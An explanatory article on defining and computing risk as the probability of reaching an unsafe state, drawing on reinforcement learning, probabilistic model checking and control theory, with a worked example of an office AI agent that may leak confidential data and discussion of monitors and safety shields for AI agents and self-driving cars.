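# Risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state: defining, computing and learning it

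## What it means to call risk the chance of reaching an unsafe state

"Risk" usually refers to both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. In a narrower technical sense, it is the probability that a system, given how it behaves now, will enter one of the situations its designer has marked as harmful. If a delivery robot falls down the stairs on 1 run in 200, the risk per run is 0.005. Control theory, reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards) and probabilistic model checking (in which a program computes such probabilities on a formal model of a system) all use risk in this sense. Engineers have applied probabilistic model checking to airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). Since 2025 researchers have applied this definition of risk to language models and to the software agents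 that run on them.

### States, actions and policies

A state describes the system and its surroundings at one moment, and it should include everything that affects what happens next. The modeller must first decide what that is. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game called First Orchard. The players throw a die to pick fruit from four trees. If the die shows a raven, the raven moves a step closer, and the players lose if it arrives before they have picked all the fruit. The state has to record the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the current throw. It can leave out the number of players, because they play as a team, and the contents of the basket, because picked fruit no longer affects the game. A smaller version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and the raven two steps away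 has 90 states, while the full game has about 22,500.

An action is something the agent can choose to do in a state. The player has few choices in Orchard. If the die shows an apple, the player takes an apple. The player can choose any of the remaining fruit only when the die shows the basket.

A Markov decision process (MDP) lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It can be deterministic ("take from the fullest tree") or random ("toss a coin"). Once the policy is fixed, each state has just one set of probabilities for the next state. The result is a Markov chain, which Volk and colleagues define as an MDP with one choice per state. An MDP therefore has no single risk unless we specify a policy or ask for the lowest or highest risk over all policies.

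The "Markov" assumption is that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state (and action). The modeller can always add relevant history to the state to satisfy this assumption. For example, if an agent that has met two refusals is more likely to try a workaround, the state should include the number of refusals. However, the number of states grows quickly as more information is added.

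Now take an office agent, an AI system that answers requests from a company's files. Its model has four states. In Start, a request has come in. In Holding, the agent has confidential data in its working memory. In Done, it has answered the request and nothing has leaked. In Leaked, confidential data has gone to somebody who should not have it. Leaked is the only unsafe state. Done and Leaked are both absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves them once it has entered. The probabilities, invented for the purpose, are these:

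| State | Action | to Done | to Holding | to Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | read public file | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Start | read full record | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Holding | send | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Holding | redact first | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Reading the public file is enough for most requests, but one time in five the file turns out to contain something confidential. "Redact first" means the agent tries to remove the confidential part before it answers. This usually works, but one time in five the agent finds that it still has confidential data and must decide again, and one time in fifty it misses some and sends it.

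Holding is a deliberately awkward state. Nobody has been harmed yet, and a leak is not yet inevitable (if it were, the state would be irrecoverable), but every leak passes through this state.

### The definition

The standard definition for reinforcement learning comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They take an MDP in which some states are "error states", states that it is undesirable or dangerous to enter. Call the set of them Φ. For a fixed policy π, the risk of a state x is

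ρ(x) = Pr( xᵢ is in Φ for some i ≥ 0, given that x₀ = x and the agent follows π ).

Here x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the states the system passes through. The risk of x is the probability that the system ever reaches a state in Φ if it starts in x and the agent follows its policy. This risk is 1 if x is already in Φ and 0 if x is a harmless end state such as Done. For every other state, it depends on the policy.

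Suppose that the office agent, whenever it is in Holding, sends half the time and redacts half the time. Write h for the risk of Holding. Sending leaks with probability 0.1. Redacting leaks at once with probability 0.02, and with probability 0.20 it puts the agent back in Holding, where the risk is h all over again. So

h = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.20h) = 0.06 + 0.1h,

which gives h = 0.06 / 0.9, or about 0.067. One visit to Holding in fifteen ends in a leak.

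The definition sets no time limit. This does no harm in the office example because runs end quickly. The agent stays in Holding with probability 0.1 at each decision, so the chance that it is still there after five decisions is 1 in 100,000. But for a system that runs indefinitely, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can be useless as a measure of risk. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that a system under random disturbances of unbounded size, such as Gaussian noise, can have zero probability of staying safe for all time. Its risk is then 1 however good the controller is. To avoid this, risk can be defined as the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon.

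Laurenti and Lahijanian use the probability that the system stays inside a safe set for H steps, as is common in control theory. They note that this equals 1 minus the probability of reaching the unsafe set in those H steps. A controller with "probabilistic safety 0.995" and a robot with "risk 0.005" therefore have the same probability of reaching an unsafe state over the same horizon.

### Risk as a cost paid once

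Most algorithms for MDPs compute or learn one kind of quantity, the expected sum of the rewards or costs that an agent collects along its path. "The path touches Φ at some point" does not look like a sum. Geibel and Wysotzki showed that it becomes one under a suitable choice of cost. Charge the agent as follows for a step from x to x′:

c(x, x′) = 1 if x is outside Φ and x′ is inside it, and 0 otherwise.

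Now add up the costs along a path. The path Start, Holding, Holding, Leaked has costs 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 1. The path Start, Holding, Done has costs 0 and 0. Because Leaked is absorbing, no path can cross into it twice, so the total is always either 1 (the path entered Φ) or 0 (it did not). The expected value of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p. Hence, for every state x outside Φ,

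ρ(x) = E[ c(x₀, x₁) + c(x₁, x₂) + c(x₂, x₃) + … , given that x₀ = x ].

The proof is short, but it uses two conditions that are easy to break in practice.

One condition is that the model counts at most one leak per run. If the office agent could leak again after a first leak, each leak would add 1 to the sum. The expected sum would then be the average number of leaks per run, which is not a probability and can be larger than 1.

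The other is that the sum has no discounting. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more and infinite sums stay finite. Discounting the cost of failure in this way makes the computed risk too low, especially for failures that take a long time to arrive. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen on the hundredth step contributes 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, when the true risk is 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001), an earlier paper on the same problem, therefore computes two quantities for each policy, a discounted value and an undiscounted risk. Anyone who adds a failure cost to standard learning software without changing the default discount will underestimate the risk.

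Control theorists also compute this probability using a product or a maximum. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) assign each step a 1 if the state is in the safe region and a 0 if it is not, then multiply these numbers along the path. The product is 1 only if every step was safe, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe. They also assign 1 to unsafe steps and 0 to safe ones, then take the maximum over the path, whose expected value is the probability of ever being unsafe. Both expected values can be computed backwards from the last step, one step at a time. With the maximum, the unsafe state need not be absorbing, because a second visit cannot raise the maximum above 1. The sum has the advantage that learning algorithms designed for sums of rewards can estimate it without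 modification.

From the risk of a state it is one step to the risk of an action. Let the agent take action u in state x first, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follow the policy from then on. The chance of harm is the average of the risks of the states where it might land:

ρ(x, u) = the sum, over all next states x′, of Pr(x′ given x and u) × ρ(x′).

In Holding, the office agent tosses a coin to choose between "send", which has a risk of 0.1, and "redact first", which has a risk of 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.067, or 0.033. The risk of Holding is the average of the two, 0.067. In Start, "read full record" always leads to Holding, so its risk is also 0.067. "Read public file" leads there one time in five, so its risk is 0.013.

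Somebody supervising the agent would want these last two figures. Neither way of reading a file can leak anything by itself (both have a zero in the last column of the table), but their risks differ by a factor of five because of what each makes possible later. An action's risk therefore depends on what the agent does next, and nobody can quote it without stating or implicitly assuming that behaviour. For example, the risk of 0.033 for "redact first" includes the chance that the agent ends up back in Holding and then sends the data unredacted. If the agent redacted every time, the same action would have a risk of 0.025.

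### Variance, worst cases and large penalties

"Risk" already had several meanings in reinforcement learning before this one. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) sort these meanings by what they measure. Some methods measure the variance of the return, which is the total reward of a run, and others measure its worst possible value. They list the probability of visiting error states as a separate criterion, citing Geibel and Wysotzki.

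Variance measures how much the return differs from run to run. It is a reasonable concern in finance, where a bad outcome is a low return, but it is a poor guide to how often a system does a particular harmful thing. Geibel and Wysotzki observed that a policy can have low variance and high risk, and they describe a case with no variance at all, for which variance-based methods are unsuited. In the office, suppose the agent earns 10 for every answer it sends, even one that leaks, because nobody notices leaks. The return is then 10 on every run and its variance is zero, but the risk from Holding is still 0.067.

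Recording the leaks only partly fixes this. If a run has only two possible returns, G apart, and the lower one has probability p, the variance is G² × p × (1 − p). This is the same at p = 0.067 as at p = 0.933, so a policy that almost always leaks has the same variance as one that rarely does. Designers who use variance normally subtract some multiple of it from the average return. The average does differ between those two policies, but the variance still doesn't help to distinguish them. Variance can also be large when there is no risk of a leak, as with an agent that never touches confidential data and whose tasks pay either 0 or 100 depending on the customer's mood.

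The worst-case criterion scores a policy by the lowest return it could produce, so it ignores probabilities. In the office, reading the public file and reading the full record can both end in a leak. Ignoring any small bonus for the fuller record, their worst returns are the same, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer a risk of 0.013 to a risk of 0.067. When almost any action has a tiny chance of going wrong, the criterion tends to rule out every action or fail to rank them. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged it typically too restrictive. Their method instead changes how the agent learns. After each step, a learning agent compares what it expected with what it now expects, and their method gives unpleasant surprises more weight than pleasant ones. This makes the agent more cautious but doesn't show how often it will fail.

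That leaves the most common practice, which is to give failure a large negative reward and maximise the expected return as usual. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large penalty hides how likely failure is. Some numbers make the point. Let the office agent earn 10 for reaching Done and an extra 1 for reading the full record, which makes for a better answer, and let a leak cost K. With the coin-tossing policy in Holding, the expected returns are

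- for the full record, 1 + 0.933 × 10 − 0.067K, or about 10.33 − 0.067K
- for the public file, 0.987 × 10 − 0.013K, or about 9.87 − 0.013K.

At K = 5, the full record scores higher, 10.0 to 9.8, but at K = 10 the public file does, 9.73 to 9.67. The preference flips at K = 8.75. A designer who picks a penalty of 5 because it "seems severe" has accepted a leak on one request in fifteen, and the score of 10.0 does not show this. Choosing an enormous K does not help much either, since it pushes the agent towards the least risky option, however much less useful that option is, and still does not reveal how risky it is. Nobody can work out the risk from the score alone. With K = 100, a perfectly safe job worth 9 and a job worth 10 with a 0.9% chance of a leak have the same expected return.

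I think penalties are compatible with this definition of risk, as long as somebody computes the probability separately and looks at it. The algorithm in Geibel's 2001 paper itself penalizes risk by using a weighted combination of value and risk, and it adjusts the weight until the risk falls below a limit that the user has set.

Defining risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state also has limitations. It treats all unsafe states alike, so leaking one phone number counts as much as leaking the payroll, unless the designer keeps a separate figure for each kind of harm. It also requires someone to mark the unsafe states beforehand. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) restate Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, then propose a different one for agents that are still exploring. Their agent remembers situations it has handled,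 and a state has risk 0 if it lies within a set distance of one of them and risk 1 if it does not. This is a sensible warning for a helicopter learning to hover, because the crashes happen in the unfamiliar region. But the definition measures unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar state may be harmless. It indicates danger only under the assumption, which García and Fernández make explicit, that the familiar region contains no error states.

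### Where the idea came from

Several fields contributed to this notion of risk, and the oldest line of work leading to it is model checking. Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace its probabilistic form to the 1980s, when computer scientists who wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct developed ways to compute the probability that a program meets a specification written in formal logic. A later logic called PCTL let users state requirements that include probabilities, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs. One of the simplest such requirements is "The probability of ever reaching a state labelled Leaked is at most 0.01", and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that requirements for safety-critical systems are typically this simple. Checking them is hard because the models are large and the probabilities are small. Some technical standards for such systems specify acceptable probabilities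 or rates of failure, so the computed probabilities have a practical use.

The idea entered artificial intelligence through planning. Classical planners looked for a sequence of actions that provably reaches a goal. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, instead judged a plan by whether its probability of success reached a threshold. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (1994) likewise sought plans that succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, for an ε that the user supplies. This is close to a limit on risk, but a plan can fail to reach its goal without harming anyone. In the office example the two coincide only because every run ends in either Done or Leaked. If the agent could also decline the request, declining would lower its probability of success without raising the risk of a leak. Geibel and Wysotzki cite later work in probabilistic planning, by Fulkerson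 and others in 1998, as a forerunner of their own approach. Geibel's 2001 paper, which uses the term "fatal states", brought the definition into reinforcement learning and explicitly contrasted it with the usual definition of risk as variance.

Control theory arrived at this definition of risk by extending a yes-or-no question. Abate and colleagues explain that, for a system without randomness, reachability is the question of whether the state will enter a given set within some time. In a system with randomness, different paths from the same starting point have different likelihoods, so the answer becomes a probability. When the set is unsafe, the controller's task is to make that probability small. Their worked example has low stakes. Several rooms must stay within a prescribed temperature range when only one heater can run at a time, and the unsafe event is leaving that range. The same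 mathematics applies to keeping aircraft a safe distance apart, and air traffic control was among the problems that motivated the earlier work they cite.

The fields still use different words for the same things. Error states, fatal states, the unsafe set and the complement of the safe set can all be the same set Φ, and a "controller", a "scheduler" and a "strategy" are all policies. Textbooks have begun to bring the methods together. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers how to estimate failure probabilities and analyse reachable states within one framework. In all of these traditions, the set Φ is an input. A model checker computes the probability of reaching the states labelled "unsafe", but it does not check whether the modeller labelled the right ones.

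## Deciding which states count as unsafe

In the office example, the designer marked one state, Leaked, as unsafe. Real systems have too many states to mark one at a time, so designers write conditions instead, such as "the car is within half a metre of a pedestrian". A state is unsafe if the condition is true in it. Logicians call such a condition a predicate.

### States where harm has happened, and states where it must

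Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, divide states into three groups. A safety violation is a state that the engineer has marked as harmful. An irrecoverable state is not yet a violation, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. All other states are safe. Their example of an irrecoverable state is a car heading for a pedestrian and already too close to stop.

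A car moving at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. If it can't swerve, a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead makes the state safe and one standing 10 metres ahead makes it irrecoverable. The engineer only has to mark the collision as unsafe, and the 15-metre boundary then follows from the speed and the brakes. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to mark only the violations, because identifying the irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system behaves. They also assume that an irrecoverable state leads to harm within a fixed number of steps. For this car the limit is the two seconds it needs to stop, so a planner with an accurate model that looks two seconds ahead will find every irrecoverable state.

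Drawing this boundary by eye can go badly wrong. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) simulates a gas turbine whose operator wants high power but has to limit a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The state consists of the fuel level f and the humming h. At each step the controller can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, but cannot fall below a small minimum. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

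At f = 0.95 and h = 3, the controller can no longer save the turbine, even though the current reward of 3.3 is close to the maximum of 3.6. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming climbs to 5.4, 9.2 and 14.7, and the third reward is −5.9. Any other choice of actions makes the humming at least as loud.

Hans and colleagues call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that damage will never occur from it. This definition works for a turbine without randomness, but requiring certainty is too strict for a random system like the office. Even careful redaction there misses something one time in fifty, so no policy can guarantee that nothing leaks, and both working states, Start and Holding, count as supercritical.

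Thomas and colleagues therefore sketch a version with a level p. Let ρ*(x) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state x. The state is p-irrecoverable if ρ*(x) ≥ p, and p-safe otherwise. In the office the best policy reads the public file and redacts every time, which gives

- ρ*(Holding) = 0.025
- ρ*(Start) = 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005.

At p = 0.01, Holding is p-irrecoverable and Start is p-safe. At p = 0.05 both are p-safe, and at p = 0.001 neither is. "0.01-irrecoverable" means only that no policy can get the risk from that state below 1%. With the best policy, Holding still ends harmlessly 97.5% of the time. The coin-tossing policy from the earlier example doesn't affect these labels, because the definition depends on what the agent could do.

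The designer marked only Leaked as unsafe by hand. If better software cut redaction misses from 2% to 0.5%, with the difference going to Done, ρ*(Holding) would fall to about 0.006 and Holding would become 0.01-safe without any relabelling. A designer who had also marked Holding as unsafe by hand would have to notice this and change the label.

Marking states by hand also leaves some unlabelled. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) allows for such a region alongside the safe and risky ones, and describes two ways of handling it. A permissive designer identifies dangerous states and allows the rest. A restrictive designer starts from a small safe set and expands it, so every state may count as unsafe at first. García and Fernández's rule that every unfamiliar state has risk 1 is restrictive. Defining Φ as a list of harms is permissive, because anything missing from the list counts as harmless.

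### Getting from values to a checkable condition

Safety engineers can write the list using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure widely used in aviation that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that run on large language models. In its example, a calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts and notifies people by email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues the reason.

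The analyst first lists everyone affected, here the user and the other people at the meeting, and what each values. The user values privacy, and the others value timely notice. Failing to protect a value is a loss, so the losses here are leaked private information and late notice. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements to prevent them. One requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details and no private reasons.

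No program can check "essential" or "private" as they stand, so Doshi and colleagues replace the requirement with a specification. All details of an event are private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A program can check this specification, but the specification covers more than the original concern, since it makes a dentist's appointment as private as the one in the example unless the user says otherwise.

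Conditions on physical systems usually contain a numerical threshold, which affects what the computed probability means. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 hand-written driving rules with their thresholds. The car breaks the "collision avoidance" rule for pedestrians and cyclists when it comes within 0.625 metres of one (0.5 metres times a strictness factor of 1.25). A probability computed from this rule is the probability of a near miss or worse. Reading it as the probability of hitting a person will overestimate that danger, perhaps by a lot.

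### Rules about a sequence of events

Another specification from Doshi and colleagues says that the agent must send each attendee one email directly after every change to an event. A snapshot of the calendar can't show whether the agent has obeyed it. Many traffic rules also depend on history. A car moving towards a yellow light may be fine after one second and in breach after eleven. Since Φ is a set of states, the state has to include the relevant history.

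Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, a system that monitors agents and self-driving cars, do this with a countdown. Their yellow-light rule requires the car to stop within K = 100 steps of seeing a yellow light and a stop line ahead. A step is a tenth of a second, so the car has ten seconds. They add a small monitor to the state, which changes as follows:

| Monitor now | What the car does in this step | Monitor next |
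|---|---|---|
| idle | is moving, with yellow light and stop line ahead | wait(100) |
| wait(i), any i | stops | idle |
| wait(i), i above 0 | keeps moving | wait(i − 1) |
| wait(0) | keeps moving | violation |
| violation | anything | violation |

A full state is now a pair, the traffic situation and the monitor's position. The rule about time has become "never enter a state where the monitor's position is violation". Violation is absorbing, so the methods for computing the probability of reaching an unsafe state apply without change. Adding the monitor increases the number of states. It has 103 positions, and three yes-or-no facts about the traffic (yellow light, stop line, car stopped) have eight combinations, so there are up to 824 pairs.

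How the countdown is defined affects what counts as harm. Wang and colleagues record a violation only if the car is still moving one step after the count reaches zero. A car that stops on step 101 therefore still returns the monitor to idle, which gives it 10.1 seconds to stop. The extra 0.1 seconds hardly matters for the yellow light, but they use the same construction with K = 2 for emergency stops at a red light, where it allows 0.3 seconds instead of the 0.2 in the written rule.

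A rule like "the car eventually stops" needs a deadline before any state can be marked unsafe. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, explains that a rule can be broken at a definite moment only if some finite stretch of behaviour already rules out compliance. A car that has been moving for an hour could still stop, so it has not yet broken the rule. With a time limit, a car that is still moving when the limit expires breaks the rule at that moment, and that state can be marked unsafe.

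Even if a missed deadline is marked as an unsafe state, a supervisor may not be able to prevent it by blocking actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) contrasts two rules. A supervisor can enforce "no login within 3 time units of a failure" by refusing the login. It can't enforce "deliver within 3 time units of a request", because it can't stop time or make the delivery happen. For both rules, we can still define a violation state and compute the risk of reaching it.

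For "confidential file read, then email sent", the state must record whether a confidential file has been read. Schneider's monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves the monitor to "file read", where it stays, and sending an email from that state breaks the rule. To complete the construction, we add an absorbing violation state that the monitor enters on that send. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for agents, uses monitors with two to four states for similar rules, such as "no completion claim before verification".

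*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a more detailed state. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (five levels, from none to credentials), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve hand-written rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five grades, from Safe to Violated. An agent that reads customers' personal emails is at Mild. It stays at Mild if it saves a working copy that it can delete, but moves to Violated if it then emails an outside address. Only two of the 60 combinations are Violated. In both, the agent has taken an irreversible action after using the network, and has read either sensitive data or credentials.

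### Choices that move the boundary

Designers must decide how many facts to track. With n yes-or-no facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, so 3 facts give up to 8 and 20 give up to about a million, although many combinations are impossible. Wang and colleagues use three facts for a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. One of the eight combinations is unsafe. These facts don't distinguish a robot that left one minute ago from one that left nine minutes ago, even though the second is much closer to breaking a ten-minute rule. The yellow-light countdown keeps that information but adds a hundred positions.

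Some facts about a state may be unknown. *VEPA* (2026), a guardrail system for agents, describes each action by a fixed list of fields and allows "unknown" as a value. Its instructions forbid inferring authorisation or consent without positive evidence. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label personal data "yes", "no" or "unsure", and that "unsure" can trigger a question to the user. With either approach, the designer still has to decide whether a state with an unknown value counts as unsafe.

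Another choice is whether to treat an unsafe state as permanent. Wang and colleagues make a collision an absorbing state, which the system can never leave. Dhodapkar and Pishori do the same for a violation, because a sent email can't be taken back. A room that gets too cold can warm up again, so making that state absorbing would count only the first failure and ignore how long the cold lasted.

If harm is permanent and the model has no harmless ending, an agent can have a probability of 1 of reaching a violation from every state, as Dhodapkar and Pishori find for their agents. They attribute this to the memory, which never goes down, but it also depends on Violated being the only state the agent can't leave. The office agent's risk from Holding is only 0.067, rather than 1, because its runs can also end harmlessly in Done. If every Done led straight to a new request, its risk would be 1 as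 well. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and they use a fixed number of steps for their predictions.

Finally, whether a state counts as unsafe can depend on whether the agent has a safe way to stop. Suppose the office agent could decline a request while in Holding, with no chance of a leak. The lowest achievable risk there would drop from 0.025 to 0, and Holding would be p-safe at every p, even though the definition of harm hadn't changed. Hans and colleagues call a policy that leads back to safety a backup policy, and point out that an industrial plant often already has a basic controller that can serve as one. Switching the agent off doesn't always work as a backup policy, because if the household robot stops in the hallway, the stove stays on and time keeps passing.

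### How the labels go wrong

The most serious failure is leaving a hazard off the list. If the office agent sometimes deletes the original record while redacting a copy, and the model has no state for this, the computed risk of that harm is zero. Doshi and colleagues wrote their hazards as predicates, such as one that is true when private data reaches an unauthorised tool, and had a program search all runs up to a limited length. The program quickly found leaks when no policies were in force, but found none when the policies were applied. This is strong evidence, but only about the hazards they wrote down.

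Analysts often miss hazards because of where they draw the system's boundary. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses and found hazards missing from the usual analysis, including an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Analysts can also identify hazards from past failures. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines an agent's safety rules using recorded runs labelled safe or unsafe, though someone must first recognise which runs were unsafe. Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise failure from examples.

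A label can be too coarse. Dhodapkar and Pishori's classifier detects that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it can't detect whether the agent had removed the sensitive part, and they concede that this may inflate their count of violations. In the office, if "email sent after reading confidential data" counted as a leak, every run that entered Holding would end in one. The risk of reading the public file would be 0.2 instead of 0.013. Redacting would look as risky as sending, so a designer would see no reason to make the agent redact.

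Schneider points out that whether information flows from a file depends on what would have been sent if the file's contents had been different, so no monitor can settle it by watching a single run. "No send after a read" is a coarser, stricter rule that a monitor can check in a single run, and following it implies there is no flow. Checking the content of what is sent gets closer to the harm. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, checks whether an email contains a particular planted key, or whether a shared file contains somebody's credit score. This works well in a test, where the designers know the secret in advance, but in ordinary use the confidential part may be paraphrased, and the check could miss it.

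The state can also omit a fact that matters. Dhodapkar and Pishori's state records that the agent has used the network and read sensitive data, but not in which order. Suppose an agent emails a harmless greeting, then reads the payroll, then permanently deletes a scratch file. By their rules it is now at Violated, though nothing has leaked. Schneider's two-position monitor gets this case right. Omissions also make the probabilities unreliable, because the chances of the next state then depend on history that the state doesn't record. Wang and colleagues warn that their statistical guarantees limit the error from having too few recorded runs but don't cover an inadequate choice of facts.

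People also disagree about what counts as harm. Perhaps the company's lawyers consider job titles confidential and its managers don't. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, adjusts the priorities between groups of driving rules to fit people's stated preferences between trajectories as closely as possible. This helps if people mostly agree, but otherwise the result is a compromise that may be nobody's view. Gleirscher's framework allows several risk models of the same process, one for each analyst's view. Computing the risk under both the lawyers' and the managers' definitions shows whether their disagreement matters. They can drop it if the figures are 0.013 and 0.014, but if the figures are 0.013 and 0.2, somebody with authority has to choose a definition.

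### A scratch and a death

If states are classed only as safe or unsafe, a car that scrapes bollards and a car that runs people over can both have a risk of 0.001. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) argue in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the probability of a harmful outcome does not necessarily indicate its severity.

One reply is to define several unsafe sets and give each its own limit, as aviation has long done. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309 1B* classifies failures as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. According to the summary in *AC 25.1309-1*, major failures must average fewer than 1 per 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones fewer than 1 per billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites a European standard for vertical take-off aircraft that allows minor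 failures once per thousand flight hours. These limits are rates per hour, but the same scheme works for probabilities per run.

This reply keeps the definition of risk, since each figure is still the probability of reaching a marked set. But if the office model treats every leak as an absorbing state, the run stops at the first one, and an agent that would leak a phone number and then the payroll is recorded as having leaked only the phone number. The run has to continue after the lesser harm, and the model has to record each kind of harm separately.

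The other reply is to measure how large each violation is. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a car a violation score of 1 metre if it strays over the lane divider by 1 metre at its farthest point. Chapman and colleagues take the largest distance outside the allowed region along each path, then average it over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Measuring size instead of probability can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose one controller lets a tank overflow by 1 centimetre on 10% of runs, and another by 1 metre on 1% of runs. The second is a tenth as likely to overflow, but its average overflow across all runs is ten times as large (1 centimetre against 0.1).

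*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) shows that the yes-or-no version is a special case of the graded one. If each state scores ½ outside the allowed region and −½ inside it, the largest score along a path is ½ if the path ever leaves the region and −½ otherwise. If p is the probability of leaving, the average largest score is p × ½ − (1 − p) × ½ = p − ½, so requiring an average of at most ε − ½ is the same as requiring a risk of at most ε.

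Grading needs a scale, though. Centimetres of overflow are easy to compare with each other, but there is no obvious way to compare them with leaked phone numbers. For most systems with a few distinct kinds of harm, setting a separate limit for each kind is more practical, because it avoids that comparison and keeps each figure easy to interpret.

Once harm is unavoidable, every action has a risk of 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't help a driver who is going to hit something decide whether to brake. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) addresses cases where a car can't avoid hitting a person. It gives each rule its own measure of violation and ranks the rules by priority, without converting them to a common unit. In the 25-rule driving catalogue, for example, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are at level 10, collisions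 with vehicles at level 9 and harsh braking at level 0. With this ranking, the car brakes as hard as it can, regardless of the passengers' comfort, and hits another vehicle rather than a cyclist if it can't avoid both.

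## Choosing which probability to report

Three assessors can agree that Leaked is the only unsafe state, calculate correctly, and still report different risks for the office agent in Start: 0.067, 0.005 and 0.10. Their results differ because they made different assumptions about what the agent will do.

### Whose behaviour the figure describes

The figure of 0.067 is the risk under the policy in use, if the agent always reads the full record and then tosses a coin between sending and redacting. The lowest risk that any policy can achieve, earlier written ρ*, is 0.005, and the highest that any permitted policy can cause is 0.10. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write these two as

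V_min(x) = inf ρ_π(x) and V_max(x) = sup ρ_π(x),

where ρ_π(x) is the risk of state x under policy π, and inf and sup are the lower and upper limits over all policies, including random ones and ones that remember the past. The search is easier than it sounds. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that a policy with no randomness and no memory can always achieve the lowest risk, although with a fixed horizon its choices may depend on the time step. In a finite model the same is true of the highest risk. For the office, this leaves four policies to compare:

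| | send every time | redact every time |
|---|---|---|
| read public file | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| read full record | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The probability of a leak under the policy in use is the one for estimating next month's leaks and comparing with a log of incidents. At 1,000 requests a month, it predicts about 67 leaks. The best policy would cause about 5, so the agent could avoid most leaks by behaving differently.

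The lowest risk helps to decide whether to give an agent the job. If the company tolerates one leak per 1,000 requests, a lowest risk of 0.005 rules out every policy, and the company would have to change the agent's options, such as by letting it decline. But the lowest risk is a poor forecast, because it assumes that the agent will behave as well as possible from now on. Safety filters, which block or replace an agent's risky actions, often rely on this assumption. The filter in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) normally allows an action if the safest continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps within a limit. With a limit of 0.03, it would allow reading the full record, because redacting every time afterwards gives a risk of 0.025. That is fine if the filter then blocks sending, but a coin-tossing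 agent has a risk of 0.067 if nothing enforces the redaction.

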